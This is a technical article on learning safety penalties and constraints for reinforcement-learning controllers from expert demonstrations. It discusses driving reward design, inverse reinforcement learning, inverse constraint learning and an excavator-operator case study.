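# Learning safety penalties for control from expert demonstrations, and how they fail

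## Why a safety penalty might be learned instead of written

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and heavy machinery, often in simulation first. The score has to reflect safety as well as the job itself, so engineers commonly subtract a penalty for each collision or other unsafe event. Someone must then choose the size of the penalty and which events trigger it. A learned safety penalty instead comes from an algorithm, which takes records of skilled operators at work and fits a penalty that would account for what they avoided.

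### States, policies and the expert distribution

Take a delivery van that drives itself across a city. Its *state* is the van's position and speed together with those of the people and vehicles around it. An *action* is one setting of the steering, throttle and brake. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state once the van has acted: on a wet road, the same pressure on the brake leaves it further forward. Each step earns a reward r(s, a), and the *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

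return = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

A *demonstration* is a recorded trip by a skilled driver. The *expert distribution* describes how often such trips visit each state and action. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version, which they call an occupancy measure:

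ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Every policy has such a distribution, and it is the only thing about the policy that affects its expected return. Two policies that take the same actions in the same states equally often therefore have the same expected return under any reward function.

Researchers often compare two distributions, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over cases drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each case's probability under P to its probability under Q.

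KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The result is zero only when P and Q are identical, and the order matters. If experts brake at an amber light 90% of the time and a policy brakes 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 from expert to policy and 0.51 from policy to expert, using natural logarithms. The difference can be far larger for safety. Suppose a policy copies the experts perfectly except that it spends 1% of its time in collisions, which the experts never had. The divergence from policy to expert is infinite, but the divergence from expert to policy is only about 0.01, because the formula gives no weight to situations the experts never encountered.

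### A limit and its price

A safety requirement usually starts life as a limit: no more than so many collisions per thousand trips. Let c(s, a) be a cost, for example 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, and let D(π) be its expected total over a trip, discounted like the reward. The constrained problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The standard treatment introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and solves

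min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) − λ[D(π) − d]

For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the policy in effect trains on the reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a). The limit has become a penalty, and λ is its price: the amount of task reward that offsets one unit of cost. During training the algorithm keeps revising the price,

λ ← max(0, λ + η[D(π) − d])

with η a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is slack. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this kind of training, came with a plain illustration: a car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision, and the designer, having chosen an acceptable collision rate, lets the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

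A fixed penalty can fail to produce the best behaviour that a safety limit allows. Suppose the van can drive briskly, earning a reward of 20 per trip with 0.05 collisions, or carefully, earning 18 with 0.01. The two styles score equally when the penalty is 50 per collision. A lower penalty favours brisk driving, and a higher one favours careful driving. If the limit is 0.02 collisions per trip, the best permitted behaviour is to drive briskly on a quarter of trips and carefully on the rest, but no fixed penalty singles out that mix. At 49 the van breaks the limit, and at 51 it gives up reward to be safer than required. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove a similar result for a small non-convex problem, where every fixed coefficient leads to one of two extremes and none gives the constrained optimum.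 Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can be slow. In an example they replicate, a search for the coefficient that would make a neural network 50% sparse took seven full training runs.

The adjustable multiplier has problems too. In the van example, it would rise past 50, fall once the collision rate was well below the limit, and then rise again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that existing multiplier methods oscillate and frequently break the limit, and that their own controller cuts violations by up to 74%. A cap on the multiplier can also keep it too low to enforce the limit. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a cap of 2 left the cost in one simulated drone task at about 13 times the limit, while a cap of 5 brought it to under a quarter of the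 limit. In tasks where costs were already low, high caps could reduce the reward for no benefit.

A limit on D(π) also does not ban very costly states. D(π) is an average, and Liu and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy the limit while still visiting such states, provided it does so rarely enough.

### How much reward buys one accident

Many published reward functions for driving use a numerical penalty for unsafe behavior instead of a limit on it. These penalties have strange implications that are easy to work out.

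Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a simulated urban car whose reward includes 25 for arriving, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −10 for hitting a vehicle. Standing still earns nothing, since the terms for speed and progress are both zero at rest. Let p be the probability of arriving, and suppose every failed trip ends with the car hitting a pedestrian. On the terminal terms alone, driving beats standing still whenever

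25p − 15(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 0.375

So a policy that hits a pedestrian on up to 62.5% of its trips outscores one that never sets off. For collisions with vehicles, the figure is about 71%. The other reward terms do not obviously correct this. One time step at the target speed adds 0.7, while an extra percentage point of risk of hitting a pedestrian lowers the expected reward by 0.40, not counting the speed and progress rewards that a crash would also cut off. Of that 0.40, 0.15 comes from the penalty and 0.25 from the lost arrival reward.

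Knox, Allievi and colleagues worked out the general form of this calculation some years earlier, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Take three outcomes, a crash, an idle car and a successful trip, with returns G(crash), G(idle) and G(success). The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked at the p that satisfies

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Nine of the reward functions they examined allowed the estimate. Seven of the nine scored a drive that crashes halfway above leaving the car parked, so that for these no crash rate at all would have favoured staying put. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies.)

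Later rewards have the same problem. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets arrival at +100 and collision at −50. Counting only those two terms, a car that crashes on just under two-thirds of its trips and arrives on the rest still scores better than one that does nothing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, but cars drive on afterwards. A car that incurs one collision penalty on every trip and still reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25 each time. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for filling a simulation with varied drivers, but it shows that the weight can be set with little regard to the harm of a crash.

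The trained cars do not necessarily crash at such rates. A car that can avoid a pedestrian while giving up little reward will do so even if the penalty for a collision is small. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding the collision means giving up a lot of reward, or when the car cannot yet drive well, and those are the cases a penalty is meant for.

The obvious fix is a much larger penalty. If the designer will accept one pedestrian collision per million trips, an arrival reward of 25 calls for a penalty of about 25 million. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that an untrained car facing such a penalty may correctly learn that its driving is too dangerous and stay parked permanently. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and increasing it to its true value as the driving improves.

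Li and Okhrin add a separate risk cost, based on the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, and train under a limit on that cost, enforced with a multiplier. On 75 held-out traffic scenarios, the average risk to other road users was 0.398 for a car trained on the reward alone, 0.158 when the risk cost entered the reward as a penalty, and 0.071 for their full system at the tightest limit. The limit does not explain all of the improvement, since a version that kept it but lacked the network's memory of past time steps averaged 0.213, worse than the plain penalty. Risk varied widely across scenarios in every case.

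The multiplier sets how heavily the cost counts, but a person still has to define the cost. Li and Okhrin's cost combines average risk, inequality of risk and worst-case harm, with weights chosen by hand. Some requirements are hard to write down even in this way. The safe gap for merging onto a motorway, an example from Liu and colleagues, shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Drivers judge this gap every day, but few could state the rule they use.

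### Working backwards from good driving

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by starting with the dynamics and a record of good behaviour, then finding the reward that the behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and gave the first algorithms for it. They also identified its central difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly, because every policy is optimal under it.

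Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to argue for learning a reward from demonstrations. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". So one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles, and an algorithm fitted weights to a list of features such as the current lane and the distance to the nearest car. The fitted weight on a collision was −0.0767 for a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and +0.2340 for a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm was not told whether collisions were good or bad. People still chose the features, however, and the paper's guarantee covers how well the resulting policy performs, not whether the weights match the driver's own.

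Inverse constraint learning takes the task reward as known, such as a reward for prompt delivery, and infers only a constraint, which accounts for whatever expert behavior the reward cannot explain. If every experienced driver goes around a certain square even though driving through it is quicker, the algorithm infers that something in the square is off limits. Researchers used the same reasoning to learn an infraction penalty from the records of excavator operators.

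### Three ways the inference can fail

Suppose the van is trained with a learned penalty and then hits someone. The cause could be the data, the assumptions used to interpret the data, or what the van learned from the penalty. Fixing one of these may not fix the others.

Skilled drivers seldom come close to an accident, so their records contain little information about the states where a penalty matters most. The records also don't show why a state is missing. Drivers may have stayed out of a flooded underpass because it was dangerous, or because no delivery ever took them there. Another thousand hours from the same drivers on the same routes would mostly repeat the existing data.

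To infer a cost from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of what the person was trying to achieve, what they knew, and how reliably they chose well. If that model is wrong, the inferred cost can be wrong too. Suppose drivers slow down before a junction because their employer monitors fuel use. An algorithm built on the assumption that they care only about time and safety will wrongly infer a hazard at the junction. More data can make this error worse, because the estimate becomes more certain without becoming more accurate.

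A penalty can match the demonstrations closely, and hold up on new trips by the same drivers, but still fail once a policy is trained against it. Training searches for high scores, and the policy can find them in states where the penalty is mistakenly low. Knox and colleagues give an example of this problem with a hand-written reward, in which a car drives in circles, collecting a reward for progress on each lap, and never reaches its destination. They object to calling this "reward hacking" because the term blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. A flaw in a learned penalty may be much harder to spot, because it can lie in states that no expert ever entered, which checks against the experts' own driving would not cover.

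## A complete example: an infraction penalty learned from excavator operators

People usually learn to operate an excavator under an instructor, whose time is expensive and who can give different scores to trainees of similar skill. In *Automatic Evaluation of Excavator Operators using Learned Reward Functions*, Agarwal, Andrews and colleagues (2022) built a program to score trainees instead, by comparing how they handle the machine at each moment with how good operators do. Recruiting new trainees for a trial would have taken too long, so they tested the program by using its scores as the reward for training a policy to operate the machine. The study is therefore a small but complete example of a learned safety penalty, from raw logs to trained controller.

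### From operator logs to a reward

The operators worked in Vortex, a simulator made by CM Labs, which also helped fund the study. They had to move the excavator's bucket about ten metres to a fixed goal, coordinating the swing of the cab with the boom, stick and bucket, without hitting the surrounding poles, balls and equipment.

Forty people took part. Each session received a score from −100 to 0 (best) under a preset rule, with automatic deductions for infractions. The researchers counted the seven people who scored above −25 as experts, and five of them supplied the training data.

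At every time step the simulator logged five infraction readings: poles touched, poles knocked over, balls knocked, collisions with equipment, and contact with the environment. A small neural network compresses these five numbers into a two-dimensional encoding, which takes the form of a normal distribution with a mean and a variance in each dimension. Training pushes the network to make the encoding predict the sum of the five readings, S, and to keep the encoding close to a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

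loss = (S − Ŝ)² + KL(q ‖ N(0, 1))

Here Ŝ is the predicted sum and q is the encoding.

A second network models how the operator handles the machine. It compresses the last 32 readings of engine torque, engine power and fuel consumption into an eight-dimensional encoding, then uses the encoding to predict the next readings. To continue an expert's pattern of readings, the network must represent that pattern in some form.

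The researchers then froze both networks and scored each action of a new operator, human or machine, as follows:

R = R_G + R_D + R_S

R_G = 1 − distance from the bucket to the goal

R_D = 1 − KL(handling encoding ‖ experts' handling)

R_S = 1 − KL(infraction encoding ‖ experts' infractions)

R_S is the learned penalty. To see how it behaves, take the experts' distribution to be a standard normal. An encoding with mean m and variance v in each dimension then has a divergence of

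½ Σ (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

Suppose a step with no infraction has mean 0 and variance 1 in both dimensions. The divergence is 0 and R_S is 1. If a collision moves one of the means to 3, the divergence is 4.5 and R_S drops to −3.5. One step in collision would then reduce the reward as much as holding the bucket 4.5 metres further from the goal for one step. The size of this penalty depends on how far apart the training happened to place the two encodings, rather than on anyone's choice.

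The paper calls the comparison distribution the experts' distribution, but the formula uses the symbol that earlier stood for the standard normal, so it is unclear which is meant. The two should be similar if training pulled the experts' encodings towards the standard normal, as the loss encourages. But if the formula uses the standard normal, the experts affect the penalty only through the network's weights. Either way, the method scores resemblance to the experts, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would search for a reward that they were maximising.

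The policy is another small network. Agarwal and colleagues trained it for 500 episodes with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An episode lasts at most 280 steps and ends early if the bucket reaches the goal. This creates some incentive to arrive late, because R_D and R_S can each provide a reward of up to 1 per step until then. Fitting the two encoders took two to three hours on a modest computer, and training a policy took four to five hours.

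### What the trained policies did

Agarwal and colleagues trained one policy on the task reward R_G alone and others with one or both of the learned terms added.

| | Total infractions | Average torque (%) | Average power (%) | Average fuel consumption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 24–34 | 10–20 | 3–5 |
| Policy, task reward only | 35 | 51.73 | 26.77 | 5.77 |
| Policy, with dynamics term | 18 | 45.61 | 22.63 | 5.01 |
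| Policy, with safety term | 0 | 51.28 | 26.84 | 5.71 |
| Policy, with both terms | 1 | 46.44 | 23.72 | 5.12 |

The safety term cut infractions from 35 to 0 and left the handling almost unchanged. The dynamics term roughly halved the infractions, even though it contains no information about them. Gentler handling may knock over fewer poles, but chance could also explain some of the difference, because the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. For the same reason, the one infraction with both terms doesn't show that the dynamics term interferes with the safety term. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the safety term's effect.

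Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the final policy closely emulates an expert's dynamics, which overstates the results. With both reward terms, fuel consumption came close to the experts' range, but torque stayed at 46%, against a range of 24–34%. The combined reward closed 84% of the gap between the task-only policy and the top of the experts' range for fuel consumption, 45% for power and only 30% for torque.

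### How much came from the experts

The simulator defined and counted the infractions before any learning, so a designer could have subtracted the count S from the task reward with no operators and no encoder. Agarwal and colleagues did not train a policy that way, and their only baseline is the task reward with no safety term. The results therefore cannot show whether the expert data contributed to the fall from 35 to 0. Any penalty that rose with S might have done as well.

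The choice of experts makes the problem worse. A hand-written rule deducted points for infractions, and the operators with few deductions became the experts. The penalty then rewarded having as few infractions as they did. A slow, cautious beginner could have qualified as an expert, and a veteran who clipped several poles might not have. The data therefore already reflected the designers' view of what counts as unsafe, and the penalty could do little more than reproduce it.

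That view is also crude because the encoder's target is the plain sum of the readings, so one touched pole counts the same as one collision with equipment. A pole that falls after the bucket touches it would presumably add to two of the readings, and so count more than hitting another machine. The training objective does not push the encodings of different kinds of infraction apart when their totals are equal.

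Good operators also commit few infractions, so the encoder has little data to learn from. The experts' total in the results is zero. If every reading in the training data had been exactly zero, the weights that multiply those readings would never have changed, because the correction to such a weight is proportional to the reading. The encoding of a collision would then have depended on the random values the network started with. The real case was probably less extreme, since a score above −25 leaves room for a few infractions. Even so, the penalty for a serious event is extrapolated from data with almost no infractions. Agarwal and colleagues show that the network gives distinct encodings to widely different infraction values, but an untrained network would usually do that too, and distinct encodings don't establish that worse events lie further from the experts. The 33 people who failed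 to qualify had presumably produced plenty of real infractions, but the researchers kept those records for evaluation.

The safety term depends only on the five readings. These register contact but not near misses, so a bucket that swings half a metre over a worker's head gets the same penalty as one that swings with nobody nearby.

The policy has even less information, because its inputs are the positions and velocities of the excavator's own moving parts, not the locations of obstacles. It can avoid the poles because the start and goal never change, so a path that was clear in training stays clear. If someone moved a pole into that path, the policy couldn't detect it before the bucket hit it. Zero infractions therefore means only that training found a path that avoids the poles in this particular scene.

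The experiment does show that an encoder fitted to data from a few operators can supply a reward at every step. A policy trained on this reward in a detailed machine simulator can reach its goal without the infractions that occurred with the task reward alone. The learned terms also affect different things, since the safety term barely changed the handling.

### Who counts as an expert

Agarwal and colleagues chose their experts by score. The obvious alternative is to choose them by job title, as Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, which studied a plant owned by the chemical company Dow. They used 70 production plans written by several of the plant's planners to infer how heavily the planners weighed seven possible objectives, such as avoiding low stock or keeping production cycles regular. The method finds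 the weights that make the recorded plans as close to optimal as possible. It assumes that the planners share one objective and treats them as a single decision-maker. If one planner were cautious about stock and another relaxed, the fitted weights could describe a compromise that matched neither planner's priorities.

In much of the recent work on industrial control, the expert demonstrations come from a machine. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), motivated by the retirement of plant operators, presents a controller designed to learn from historical logs how to start up chemical reactors and switch paper machines between grades. But its reactor data came from 100 simulated start-ups under a conventional automatic controller with randomly varied settings. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes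 a method for learning from a plant's historical data. In its bioreactor test, the expert demonstrations were 2,112 runs of a reinforcement learning agent trained on a known reward.

A machine expert can produce as much data as researchers want, and when its reward is known, they can check whether their method recovers that reward. But it doesn't get tired, follow a supervisor's unwritten instructions, or hand over to a colleague halfway through a job, so success with its data is weak evidence that a method would work on logs from a real control room.

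*ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy on several digging tasks, using demonstrations from both software and humans. A trained agent supplied 150,000 simulated digging runs, and scripted controllers supplied 150,000 runs for each of two arm-movement tasks. Humans supplied only 2,000 runs, all for recovering from a collision. The resulting policies, which copy the demonstrations and do not infer a penalty, also worked on a real excavator.

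In *IL-ACT*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues (2026) make more use of real operator data. They began with recordings of operators from 15 dates and set aside whole dates for testing, which is sensible because two stretches of the same day's work can be nearly identical. They then retrained the policy on more than 120,000 examples labelled by a program. Starting from the operator-trained weights had mixed effects. They wrote the safety limits by hand: fixed ranges for three of the four joints, caps on speed and acceleration, and a rule that keeps each joint slow enough to stop before its limit. They ran all their tests in simulation.

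For some jobs there are hardly any experts to record. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a real 5-tonne loader manoeuvres that only a few elite operators had performed. For filling a wheel loader's bucket, *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a limited number of expert demonstrations with practice in simulation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 22 solutions for power grids, eight of which use some form of imitation. The paper recommends imitation for cases where nobody has defined a reward.

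### What to record and what to fit

A log of what operators did often leaves out why they did it, and the Dow study shows how this can distort the weights inferred from it. Dixit and colleagues turned their fitted weights into 11 statements about the planners' priorities and showed them to one of the planners, who rejected two. One of the rejected statements was that planners balance the harm of idling the plant against the harm of having too much or too little stock. The planner said they almost never idle the plant on purpose. But the plans contained a few short production gaps that nobody could explain, and Dixit and colleagues suspect that the fit lowered the weight on downtime to account for them. A safety penalty can be wrong for the same reason. If an expert's log contains a few contacts caused by a faulty joystick, and nothing marks them as accidents, the fitted penalty for contact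 will be too low.

The other rejected statement came from the form of the model. The first version used a single weight for each objective across the whole planning period, and it implied that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said the opposite was closer to the truth. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights differ between four parts of the planning period, the order reversed for the same plans, matching the planner's account. Without the interview, nobody would have had a strong reason to doubt the first result.

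Careful operators rarely hit obstacles, so researchers can also stage collisions and record how a person recovers from them. Zhai and colleagues hid obstacles in simulated soil and let an automated digger run into them. A person then took over by remote control, opened the shovel and pulled the arm clear. They recorded 2,000 recoveries in about three hours. On a real machine, each collision could have caused damage.

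A penalty can carry over to a new scene only if the record describes the surroundings. Kim and Ham, in *Human-Inspired Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Excavator Operations in Lunar Environments*, gave their simulated excavator its distance from nearby objects and the estimated time until it would hit them. They changed the layout in every episode and included a moving rover. They also fitted the demonstrations differently. They hand-picked two goals, avoiding obstacles and reaching the dump area, and the algorithm finds the weight and discount factor for each goal that make the experts' recorded actions most probable. The demonstrations therefore determine how much obstacle avoidance counts relative to progress, whereas in the excavator penalty of Agarwal and colleagues this depended on the scale of an encoding.

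On 30 new layouts, the bucket reached the dump area without a collision 73% of the time, compared with 30% for a network trained to copy the experts' actions directly. The learned weights are not the only reason for this result, because Kim and Ham also exclude in advance any action that risks an immediate collision. The agent also did not fully adopt the experts' caution. In one successful run, the human took the widest and safest way around an obstacle, while the agent took a shorter route on the other side.

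After fitting a penalty, designers still have to combine it with the rest of the reward. Agarwal and colleagues added their three terms with equal coefficients and reported no other setting. Terms with equal coefficients can differ in influence, and even a term's numerical size can be a poor guide to its effect. HOFLON, for example, chooses actions by their predicted return minus a learned penalty for actions unlike those in the logs. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) re-tested it in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, measuring both terms over all the actions available at one point in a reactor start-up. The predicted return varied by 247 units and the penalty by only 0.024, yet 4 of 15 simulated start-ups failed without the penalty and none failed with it.

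The explanation is that the model predicting the return is built from decision trees, so its output is flat over ranges of actions. Within a flat range, even a tiny penalty determines which action is chosen. Chan and colleagues also added the same penalty, at the same weight, to a smoother model of the return. Without the penalty, the smoother model failed in all 15 runs, typically by settling at too low a concentration of product. With the penalty, all 15 runs ended in thermal runaway, the overheating that a reactor's controller most needs to prevent. Far from the logged data, the smoother model's predictions were constant, so the penalty alone determined the choice of action in states where the penalty itself was unreliable. When the penalty was made 10,000 times larger, 13 of the 15 runs still failed.

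## Fitting a penalty to demonstrations

The excavator penalty measured how closely an operator's infractions resembled the experts' and ignored what else the experts could have done. That loses information, because an expert's avoidance of an action is stronger evidence of danger when the expert had a reason to take it. Most other methods compare the demonstrations with the runs a policy produces under the current penalty, then adjust the penalty to reduce the difference.

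Suppose the delivery van can reach a customer by three routes, and the task reward counts only time. Crossing the square has a return of −2, the ring road −4 and the canal road −5. All ten recorded drivers took the ring road. They gave up 2 units of return by not crossing the square, so something about the square probably deterred them. They also avoided the canal road, but it is slower than the ring road, so they had little reason to take it.

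### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach in 2008. It assumes that experts usually choose well but not perfectly, so that the probability of a run τ grows with the exponential of its return:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, Z is e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ = 0.160, so the model assigns a probability of 84.4% to crossing the square, 11.4% to taking the ring road and 4.2% to taking the canal road.

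To fit a reward, a designer describes each run by a list of features, such as seconds spent in the square, and gives each feature a weight. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, has a simple form:

gradient = experts' average features − model's expected features

The sign of the update flips for a penalty, so the penalty on a feature rises when the model's runs contain more of it than the experts' do. If each route has its own penalty, starting at zero, one update of size 1 adds 0.844 to the penalty for the square and 0.042 to the penalty for the canal road, and subtracts 0.886 from the penalty for the ring road. The probability of taking the ring road rises from 0.114 to 0.407. Later updates keep moving the penalties in the same direction without converging, because no finite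 penalty makes the unused routes impossible. In practice, the designer has to stop early or add a term that discourages large weights.

In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) fitted a penalty of this kind to three days of landings at Seattle–Tacoma airport. All the planning took place offline. They divided the airspace into cells by position, altitude and heading, and started every cell at a penalty of 100. For each landing, a search program planned a path between the same start and end points as the real flight. The update then added 10 to a cell's penalty each time the planned path visited it, and subtracted 10 each time the real aircraft did. Another learned term penalised aircraft for coming too close to each other.

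The planner multiplied the length of each stretch of path by one plus the penalty, so a kilometre through an untouched cell counted as 101 kilometres. Cells that no path entered kept their starting penalty of 100, whether they held a hazard or lay off the usual routes. Because the planner often ran out of time, Tolstaya and colleagues used only the real flights for the first 1,000 updates. Those updates could only lower penalties along flown routes. With the learned penalty, planned paths followed the real ones more closely than shortest paths did. Tolstaya and colleagues call the results safe, but they measured closeness to real flights and did not report how often planned aircraft came too near each other.

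The method's most demanding computation is finding the model's expected features, which change with every update. Each update requires solving the whole planning problem again, or at least sampling from an approximate solution, as the air-traffic study did. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit and Werling, 2020) avoids the repeated planning by deriving the reward analytically from an assumption about how experts choose each action. It reports speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude on a standard benchmark. The formula for P(τ) is also exact only when the outcome of each action is certain, which is not the case on an icy road, where a driver can have a bad run without having chosen it.

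### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods replace the hand-picked features with a classifier. The classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from an expert rather than from the current policy. Training minimises

loss = −E[log D(s, a)] over expert data − E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over policy data

where E denotes an average. The policy then trains on a reward such as log D. This is near zero where the classifier is confident that it sees an expert, and strongly negative where it is confident that it does not. The new policy supplies new data, the classifier trains again, and the two alternate. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Adding log D to a known task reward turns the classifier into a safety penalty.

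Such a method needs demonstrations and a simulator for running the policy many times. It does not need a model of the dynamics or a list of features, and plain imitation does not need a task reward either.

It can also lose the distinction that matters in the van example, between a route the drivers avoided despite a strong motive to use it and one they had almost no motive to use. The best possible classifier outputs the experts' share of the data at each point. If the policy drives as the maximum-entropy model first predicted, that share is 1/(1 + 0.114) = 0.90 on the ring road and zero on both other routes. The square and the canal road therefore get the same unlimited penalty. Real classifiers give less extreme outputs, partly because designers limit how sharply the output can change between nearby states.

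Successful training creates another difficulty. Once the policy's runs are indistinguishable from the experts', the best classifier outputs 0.5 wherever either of them goes, and its output elsewhere is arbitrary. The final classifier may then contain no usable information about the hazard, even though the policy avoids it, so a designer who wants a penalty for a different task cannot simply reuse it.

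### Inverse constraint learning

Inverse constraint learning starts from a known task reward and looks for what must be off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the maximum-entropy formula but replace adjustable weights with bans. A ban on a state, an action or a feature removes every run that contains it. Z shrinks, and each remaining run becomes more probable. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstration. Their algorithm adds bans one at a time:

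1. Compute how likely a run is to contain each candidate, given the bans so far.
2. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Choose the most likely candidate that remains.
4. If banning it would improve the fit by more than a set threshold, add the ban and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the van example, the algorithm considers the square first and then the canal road.

| Forbidden | Probability of the ring road | Likelihood of all ten demonstrations | KL divergence from demonstrations to model |
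|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.17 |
| Square | 0.731 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| Square and canal road | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Banning the square makes the demonstrations about 10⁸ times more likely, and also banning the canal road makes them only another 23 times more likely. The stopping rule determines whether the canal road is treated as unsafe or merely slower.

Scobee and Sastry stop adding bans when the next one would reduce the KL divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main tests. The two bans here reduce it by 1.86 and 0.31, so their method would add both at that threshold. It would have allowed the canal road only if that road's return had been at least 2.25 below the ring road's.

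They chose the KL divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. But this means a single trip along the ring road would produce the same two reductions, and so the same two bans. In their simulated grid world, false bans were more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely and still contain many false bans.

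More demonstrations would help, but the likelihood alone cannot show how probable it is that the canal road is unsafe, because that also depends on how common unsafe roads are. If only the square were off limits, ten drivers in a row would still all choose the ring road 4.4% of the time. If one road in fifty is unsafe, the factor of 23 raises the probability that the canal road is unsafe from 2% to about 32%. Scobee and Sastry's method treats all sets of constraints as equally probable beforehand, so it does not account for unsafe roads being rare.

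The researchers also tested the method on human demonstrations, in which sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also banned three clear squares. In the grid world it made the opposite error, missing a forbidden diagonal move because the move led away from the goal and nobody would have made it even if it were allowed. That omission would matter if a new task made the move worthwhile.

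The algorithm also needs demonstrations with no violations. One recorded trip across the square would prevent it from learning a ban on crossing, no matter how many other drivers went around. That would be a problem for logs like the excavator operators', which may contain a few violations.

A list of bans becomes impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replace the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output ranges from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed. They alternate between training a policy and updating the network. They train the policy to maximise the task reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep its expected penalty below a very small limit. The penalty for a run is 1 minus the product of ζ over its steps. The network update raises log ζ on the experts' runs and lowers it on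 the policy's. An extra term pushes outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Retraining the policy after every change to the network would be slow, so they reuse runs from an older policy, reweighted to suit the new constraint, until the old and new policies differ too much.

The constraints are described as hard, meaning that the policy may never violate them. But the network's output never reaches 1, so every run has some cost, and a limit of exactly zero would rule out every policy. In practice, the constraint is therefore a small but nonzero limit on cost.

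Later methods change parts of this loop. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) covers constraints that allow some cost on average. It adjusts the constraint against all earlier policies and stops once the latest policy visits each state and action about as often as the experts do. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user choose the level of confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. A higher level generally means forbidding more, including some safe behavior.

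### One constraint from several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint learning as a game. One player chooses a policy π, and the other chooses a cost function c and its price λ:

max over c and λ > 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the experts' policy and r is the task reward. In each round, one player finds the policy that maximises the task reward while incurring no more cost than the experts. The other player then picks the cost function that assigns the highest cost to all the policies so far, relative to the experts.

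Given enough rounds, at least one of the resulting constraints yields a policy that earns at least the experts' reward and violates the true constraint hardly more than they did, even if the experts did not drive optimally. The learned constraint may still differ from the true one, because constraints that differ only where experts never go fit the data equally well. Experts also avoid the backward reachable tube, the states from which an accident can no longer be avoided, so the fitted constraint may cover those states as well as the accident itself.

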